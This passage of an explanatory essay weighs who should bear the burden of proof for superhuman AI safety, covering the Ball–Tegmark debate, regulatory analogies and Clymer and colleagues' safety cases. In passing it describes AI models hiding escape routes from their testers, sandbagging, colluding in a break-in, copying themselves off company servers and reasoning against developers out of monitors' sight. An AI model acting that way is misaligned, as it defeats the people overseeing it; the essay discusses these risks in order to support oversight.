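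The waiting rule can be applied using his daily death toll, which comes to about 62 million deaths a year in a world of roughly 8.2 billion people. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a catastrophe that killed everyone would take about 130 times as many lives as a year's delay. The delay would therefore save lives on balance if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should wait if they think a year of research would remove a tenth of it, but at a risk of 1%, the year would have to remove about three-quarters of it.

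Bostrom's model makes short delays look more harmful than this. It gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, so an average of 40 remaining years means that 1 person in 40 dies annually. That is more than three times the rate that his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies. The simplification matters less for long delays, during which people grow older and die at a higher rate.

The larger omission is people not yet born. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today, so his analysis treats extinction as no worse than eight billion deaths. He notes that his earlier work, which included future generations, found that even very long delays could be worth it if they made extinction less likely. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic expected people to quote the paper in support of speeding up, whatever its caveats. The reply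 was that the paper's stance was only one part of a fuller view, and not the one to endorse all things considered. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for rushing, and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

In Jones's model, giving the future more weight can favor either caution or risk-taking. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ = 2). If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. But that result again compares having AI now with never having it. People who care about the distant future would lose very little of it to a delay of a few years.

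Neither the economist nor the philosopher claims to have settled policy. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, drive the work into secret or military projects, or let computing power build up until AI advances in one dangerous leap. These possibilities are good reasons to be careful about how to pause, but they also need evidence, like any other forecast. A pause that avoided these outcomes would still be worth having if it lowered the risk from AI by enough.

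### Whether caution would have stopped every invention

The economics writer Noah Smith (2025) makes a broader complaint in *My thoughts on AI safety*. He accepts that superintelligence might kill everyone and says nobody can really know, but the argument for making sure nobody builds it reminds him of a line he attributes to the writer Gregory Benford, "Never do anything for the first time." Smith says people can imagine a catastrophe from synthetic biology, social media or video games, and that even universal literacy and lower child mortality may have set humanity on a path to slowly dwindling away. He adds that people would still be hunter-gatherers if they had been afraid that farming would kill them. More criticizes the precautionary principle on the same grounds, saying it would have prevented clean water, electricity and X-rays.

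This is a strong objection to anyone who, like Yampolskiy, wants a proof of safety before anybody builds advanced AI, because the first farmers had no such proof for farming.

The waiting rule would have let farming go ahead. Different groups took it up at different times, and a village whose crops failed could starve without endangering the rest of humanity, so L was fairly small. A delay would also have taught people very little, because they learned about farming by planting crops. X-rays killed some of the people who first worked with them, including Clarence Dally, an assistant of Thomas Edison, who died in 1904. His death warned others, and people learned to use shielding. A few months of caution at the start might well have been worthwhile, but nobody had a reason to give up X-rays permanently.

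Smith could reply that this is easy to say afterwards. Someone at the time could have claimed that farming would anger the gods and destroy the world, which would have made L enormous. But they would also have needed a reason to think that waiting would make the gods less angry. Merely imagining a catastrophe gives no reason to believe that r is above zero. Smith can therefore fairly demand that people who want to delay superhuman AI explain how it could escape control and how they would use the extra time to make that less likely.

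## What developers of risky technologies have had to show

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence that would put the burden of proof on developers. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 32,000 people had signed when thezvi reproduced the text in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. They included Bengio and Hinton, as well as former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

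A commenter on the post asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met both conditions. Probably none met them before somebody built it. Regulators who approve drugs or aircraft don't wait for scientists in general to agree, let alone the public, so the statement is stricter than the rules for other dangerous products. thezvi, who signed the statement, reads it less strictly. He doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

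Dean Ball objected to the statement as soon as it appeared. He said he would have kept quiet if it had called for never building superintelligence, but the "until proven safe" part worried him because he couldn't see how research would continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, was surprised, since he assumed that part was meant to win over people like Ball. But Ball has a point, the same one fergusq made about a ban that could never be lifted.

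### Approval for AI

Ball argued about this with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, in the debate that Shapira published in November 2025. Tegmark said the law could avoid defining superintelligence by listing harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. A company would have to convince independent experts with no financial stake that its system was unlikely enough to cause these harms, and it could try again later if it failed. He called this an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

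Ball replied that regulators don't usually ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration asks a manufacturer for many positive statements about a plane's parts, for example that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. He couldn't see what the equivalent statements would be for an AI that can do almost anything.

He also expected the regulator's job to grow. He wouldn't worry much if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model would take over the world, because he thought the justices would clear every model. But he thought a board that included unions and other interested groups might block a helpful model because it would put people out of work. Tegmark agreed that this could happen.

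Ball's greatest fear was tyranny. If people have to build much of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, a ban would leave that work to one licensed group, perhaps a "global governmental cartel". This is a serious objection to a ban with a single exemption, but a weaker one to Tegmark's approval scheme, because dozens of drug companies compete under the FDA and none needs a monopoly to run clinical trials.

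Tegmark mainly argued that learning from mistakes works only below a certain level of danger. Seat belts and speed limits came after people had died in cars, but nobody proposes to sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and regulate them after the first nuclear war. Ball partly agreed. He prefers to let courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, but he accepted that if a model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the lawsuits would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most of the damage uncompensated.

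Ball and Tegmark disagreed much more about the size of the risk. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stays unregulated. He cited a paper he had written with three students and said it found that oversight failed 92% of the time in "our most optimistic scenario". The paper appears to be the work on oversight games by Engels and colleagues, which estimated failure rates from about 48% to 91% for a 400-point gap, so 92% is near the pessimistic end.

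Tegmark was also wrong to say that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's poll, as thezvi reports it, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Tegmark seems to have counted everyone who didn't support the status quo, including people who supported neither position.

Tegmark and Ball ended up fairly close on policy. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the US government. Ball said he would be open, depending on the details, to guarantees from AI companies about tests of their models. But he thinks any new system of prior approval has to meet a high burden of proof, because it would definitely impose costs to guard against an uncertain danger. So a company with no evidence either way could go ahead under Ball's approach but not under Tegmark's.

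### What drugs, aircraft and reactors need

Tegmark's best-known example was thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. He said it caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The FDA counted 17 affected children in the United States, and the usual worldwide estimate is a little over 10,000.

The actual history supports his argument better than his version of it does. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and an American company applied to sell it in 1960. The law then required the company to satisfy the FDA that the drug was safe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, had no proof that thalidomide harmed babies, but she found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. The drug wasn't on sale in the United States when doctors in Europe and Australia found the link in 1961, and most of the American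 cases came from samples that the company had given doctors or from pills bought abroad. If Kelsey had needed to prove harm before refusing, thousands more American children would probably have been born with injuries from the drug.

Today a company must test a new drug on animals, get the FDA's clearance to give it to people, and then run trials that usually grow from a few dozen volunteers to between 300 and 3,000 patients. The FDA approves the drug if its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. This standard falls far short of proof of safety because, by the rule of three, a side effect that none of 3,000 patients had could still affect 1 patient in 1,000.

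Ball is right that much of the evidence about an airliner concerns its parts. But American rules also require the manufacturer to show that any failure that would bring the plane down is "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per hour of flight. No single fault may cause such a failure. The manufacturer therefore has to support a negative, numerical claim about the whole aircraft. It does so by combining what it knows about each part, because nobody could run a billion hours of test flights.

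The legal test for a US nuclear reactor is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for the public, and applicants meet it largely by showing that the plant could cope with a list of specified accidents. Tegmark said that nobody may start building a reactor without calculating that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses that number as a benchmark rather than a legal requirement. A hundred reactors that just met the benchmark would still have about one badly damaged core per century.

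All of these regimes make the developer produce the evidence, though none demands certainty. They also let people learn by building, within limits. A drug company can try a pill on 20 volunteers, and test pilots can fly a prototype before anyone certifies it. This partly answers Ball's worry about research. Applying the same approach to AI is difficult because a bad drug reaction affects only the volunteer, whereas a superhuman AI that escaped a test might not be containable.

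Approval can also fail when the regulator relies too much on the company. The FAA left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Software that could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

### A machine that nature had already tested

Before the Large Hadron Collider started in September 2008, its builders had to answer critics who worried that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. The collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, was built to make protons collide at higher energies than any earlier machine had, so there was no direct record of safety.

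But cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, provided a natural record. They hit the Earth all the time, and some collide with more energy than the protons in the collider. Ellis, Giudice, Mangano and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that more than 3 × 10²² of these higher-energy rays had struck the Earth since it formed. The collider would produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in its working life, so the Earth had already survived the equivalent of its entire program at least 100,000 times. By the rule of three, this record alone would put the chance of disaster from running the program once more below about 1 in 33,000.

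That bound has two weaknesses. First, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay, so the Earth's survival has little detection power for that danger. Second, the bound is subject to survivorship bias, as Tegmark himself had pointed out in a short 2005 *Nature* paper with Nick Bostrom.

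White dwarfs, which are extremely dense dead stars, address both. Cosmic rays hit them too, and they are dense enough to stop a black hole that would pass through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculated that any black hole able to destroy the Earth within a time that matters would have destroyed white dwarfs much faster. But astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Their survival is evidence without survivorship bias, because people would still be here if distant white dwarfs had been destroyed.

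Physicists had a separate theoretical reason to expect such black holes to evaporate immediately, so the case for safety didn't depend on a single argument. Most of the reviewers were CERN physicists, who had an obvious interest in the answer, and CERN had a committee of outside scientists check their work.

The review is a counterexample to Ball's claim that nobody can judge whether a technology is safe without building it. But the physicists could do so because similar events had already happened in nature, in places where a disaster would have been visible. As far as anyone knows, no superhuman AI has ever occurred in nature, and there are no past outcomes to check. There is also no theory of AI behavior nearly as well tested as the physics of cosmic rays, so an AI developer has to base a safety argument on weaker evidence and theory.

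### How an AI safety case works

In several industries, developers present a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

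Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out six steps for AI that might cause a catastrophe:

1. Describe exactly what will run and where, including the AI models, the programs that monitor them and the staff who respond to alarms.
2. Turn "it won't cause a catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as a model copying itself off the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the surroundings, for example that outsiders can't steal the model.
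4. Divide the system into small units, such as one AI agent and the program that watches it.
5. Show that no unit is likely to cause one of those outcomes by itself.
6. Show that units acting together are unlikely to do so either.

Step 5 can involve some arithmetic. Suppose the company will switch everything off as soon as it catches an AI making a serious attempt at one of those outcomes. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, gets caught with probability c, and otherwise goes unnoticed. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one is:

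s ÷ (s + c)

If s is 1% and c is 49%, this comes to 2%. If there is also only a 5% chance that the AI makes any serious attempt, the total risk is 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable threshold. They warn that the attempts aren't independent, because an AI that tries and goes unnoticed may learn how the monitoring works. They suggest letting the AI practice several times before measuring its chance of success.

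Step 6 is harder. Suppose harm occurs only if an AI agent and two monitoring programs all fail, and each fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, all three happen together once in a billion times, but if they share a cause, they could happen together as often as once in 1,000. Clymer and colleagues thought it intuitively unlikely that a small organization of AIs keeping each other in check would suddenly defect together, unless they had all been hiding a willingness to do so. The break-in at Hugging Face weakens that intuition, because similar training and a shared problem were apparently enough to make hundreds of agents join in.

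A company that writes its own safety case also tends to look for reasons to conclude that its product is safe. A British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the plane was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. He wanted future documents to concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues similarly propose that, for AI, outside experts write a "risk case" against the system and the regulator h

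ear both sides, as in a trial.

### Which arguments survive superhuman AI

Every safety case rests on reasons to think that a particular AI won't do a particular harmful thing. Clymer and colleagues sort these reasons into four types and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. They rate each type on how strong it can be and on whether it still works for AI whose output people can't reliably check.

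| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | Greatest strength | Works for very capable AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is a baby | Strong | Weakly |
| Control | The robber is in jail | Strong | Moderately to strongly |
| Trustworthiness | The robber doesn't steal | Moderate, or varies by method | Moderately to strongly |
| Deference | The head of security says it's safe | Varies | Strongly |

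(Control here means restrictions placed around the AI, which is narrower than being under control in the sense used so far.)

A developer making an inability argument claims that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it. Testers choose tasks that a dangerous AI would be able to do, train the model on examples, and check that it still fails. This is the easiest argument to make for weak models, and it can be very convincing if the model fails even at much easier versions of the tasks. But developers can't make it for superhuman AI, which would by definition be good at nearly all of these tasks.

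Control arguments last longer. In these, a team of testers assumes that the AI is hostile, looks for the best ways around its restrictions, and shows that those ways fail. The team has the advantage of knowing the defenses and can try as often as it likes, but an AI that outthinks people at everything may also find an escape route that none of them thought of. OpenAI has begun using its strongest models to test its own containment. This should help as long as those models really try, but a model with the goal of escaping later would have a reason to hide the best gap it found.

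Developers who argue that an AI is trustworthy claim that it could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't. One way to support this claim is to show that the AI isn't just behaving well until it gets a good opportunity. Clymer and colleagues say this works only if real use doesn't differ too much from the tests, and they consider the difference between tasks that people can grade and tasks that they can't especially awkward. The experiments with weak overseers had the same difficulty. Another way is to examine a model's internals to check that it believes its actions are harmless. In principle, this could work for an AI of any ability. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, though, nobody had definitively located a model's beliefs, or even shown that language models have beliefs of their own apart from predicting what people would say.

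A deference argument relies on the assessment of an AI adviser that judges safety at least as well as people do. This may be the only practical way to assess a system that produces thousands of pages of technical work a day. But it first requires a trustworthiness argument to show that the adviser is honest. Clymer and colleagues suggest starting with an adviser that people can check and having it vouch for a slightly more capable one, and so on. Each step has to be sound, as in the step-by-step oversight that Engels and colleagues studied.

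The argument that a superhuman AI is safe depends almost entirely on trustworthiness. Containment might hold the first such systems for a while, and advisers might assess later ones, but both plans need an AI that someone can show behaves well without checking all of its work. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues examined 16 specific safety arguments, and none got top marks on all three of practicality, strength and applicability to very capable AI. They expected research to be needed.

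### Waiting for danger or showing safety

For several years, AI companies have mostly relied on tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which a company tests its models at set times and halts development or deployment if its protections can't manage the risks it finds. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

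This approach leaves harmless models alone and lets a company prepare protections against a specific danger, such as hacking. It works well for abilities that appear gradually and that people know how to test.

But under such a policy, a lack of evidence counts in the builder's favor. If the tests find nothing, work continues, even if the tests were bad. The policy also covers only the dangers it lists. OpenAI's 2025 framework fully tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed undermining safeguards and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) as areas that still needed research. An AI good at either could make the other tests less informative.

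When affirmative evidence of safety is required, the company can't proceed until it has adequately explained why a model won't do serious harm. In practice the two approaches overlap, since a model that fails every dangerous task provides the evidence for an inability argument. They differ when the results are unclear. Suppose a test would catch a dangerous model half the time and a new model passes. Under a capability threshold, the company could continue, but in a safety case it would have to admit that a 10% prior probability of danger has only fallen to 5.3%, and find better evidence.

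Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a requirement of this kind. As quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, it required the company to develop "an affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The burden of proof moved to the company only once its models reached a certain level of ability. This is a reasonable compromise if the company can tell when they have reached it.

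### Where the burden lay in late 2026

No American law required a company to prove that a powerful AI was safe before building or releasing it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but they decide what the framework says. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, including the risk of losing control, and to judge each of the most capable models against them before putting it on the market. This is closer to a safety case, but signing is voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules.

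In September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An outside audit is better than self-assessment, but the accord has no legal force.

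Anthropic had moved partly in the opposite direction. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026 and requires published reports on risk. But Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause does little good if a less careful company takes the lead. However, the change also means that a lack of evidence for safety is no longer enough to stop the work.

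OpenAI came closest to accepting the burden of proof, at least in writing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power.

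Some of the details directly address the weaknesses of safety cases. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone from another team has to write a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The research head, the safety head and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alarm in time. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. This is much like the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues wanted, except that the person arguing against the run and the people judging the arguments all work for the company.

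At first, the guidelines covered only this kind of training, not internal use or release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and then to public release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi, who often criticizes the company, wrote that he didn't know if the September plan would be enough, but that it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

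Outsiders have begun to check some of this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, among them METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's task as testing four claims:

- Training didn't reward models for working against their developers.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behavior.
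- Models haven't tried it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend on the last, which is about detection power. If a model can plan against its developers without leaving any trace in its written reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence.

Apollo can publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. The team has six people and four months. thezvi welcomes the project but complains that it falls short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can still choose its evaluators and limit what they see, which a drug company can't do with its reviewers at the FDA.

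A company that accepts a strict standard may fall behind competitors that don't, so OpenAI has also proposed limits for all developers. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by how well they predict text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and that a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further large advances between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a shared limit until people have better ways to understand and monitor AI.

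The limit is sensible because it ties progress to something a safety case would need, but the measure is much weaker. Pachocki concedes that companies use different test data, and that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without raising its score. OpenAI calculated its scores on its own private code, so nobody else can verify them.

A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set capability level. This would put the burden of proof on the companies, which is quite close to what Tegmark asked for.

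Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, a trustworthiness argument wouldn't be enough for the most capable AI, and developers would also have to show that people could still follow what it was doing. But InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body early in 2027, which could judge such evidence, although it would be judging the companies that founded it.
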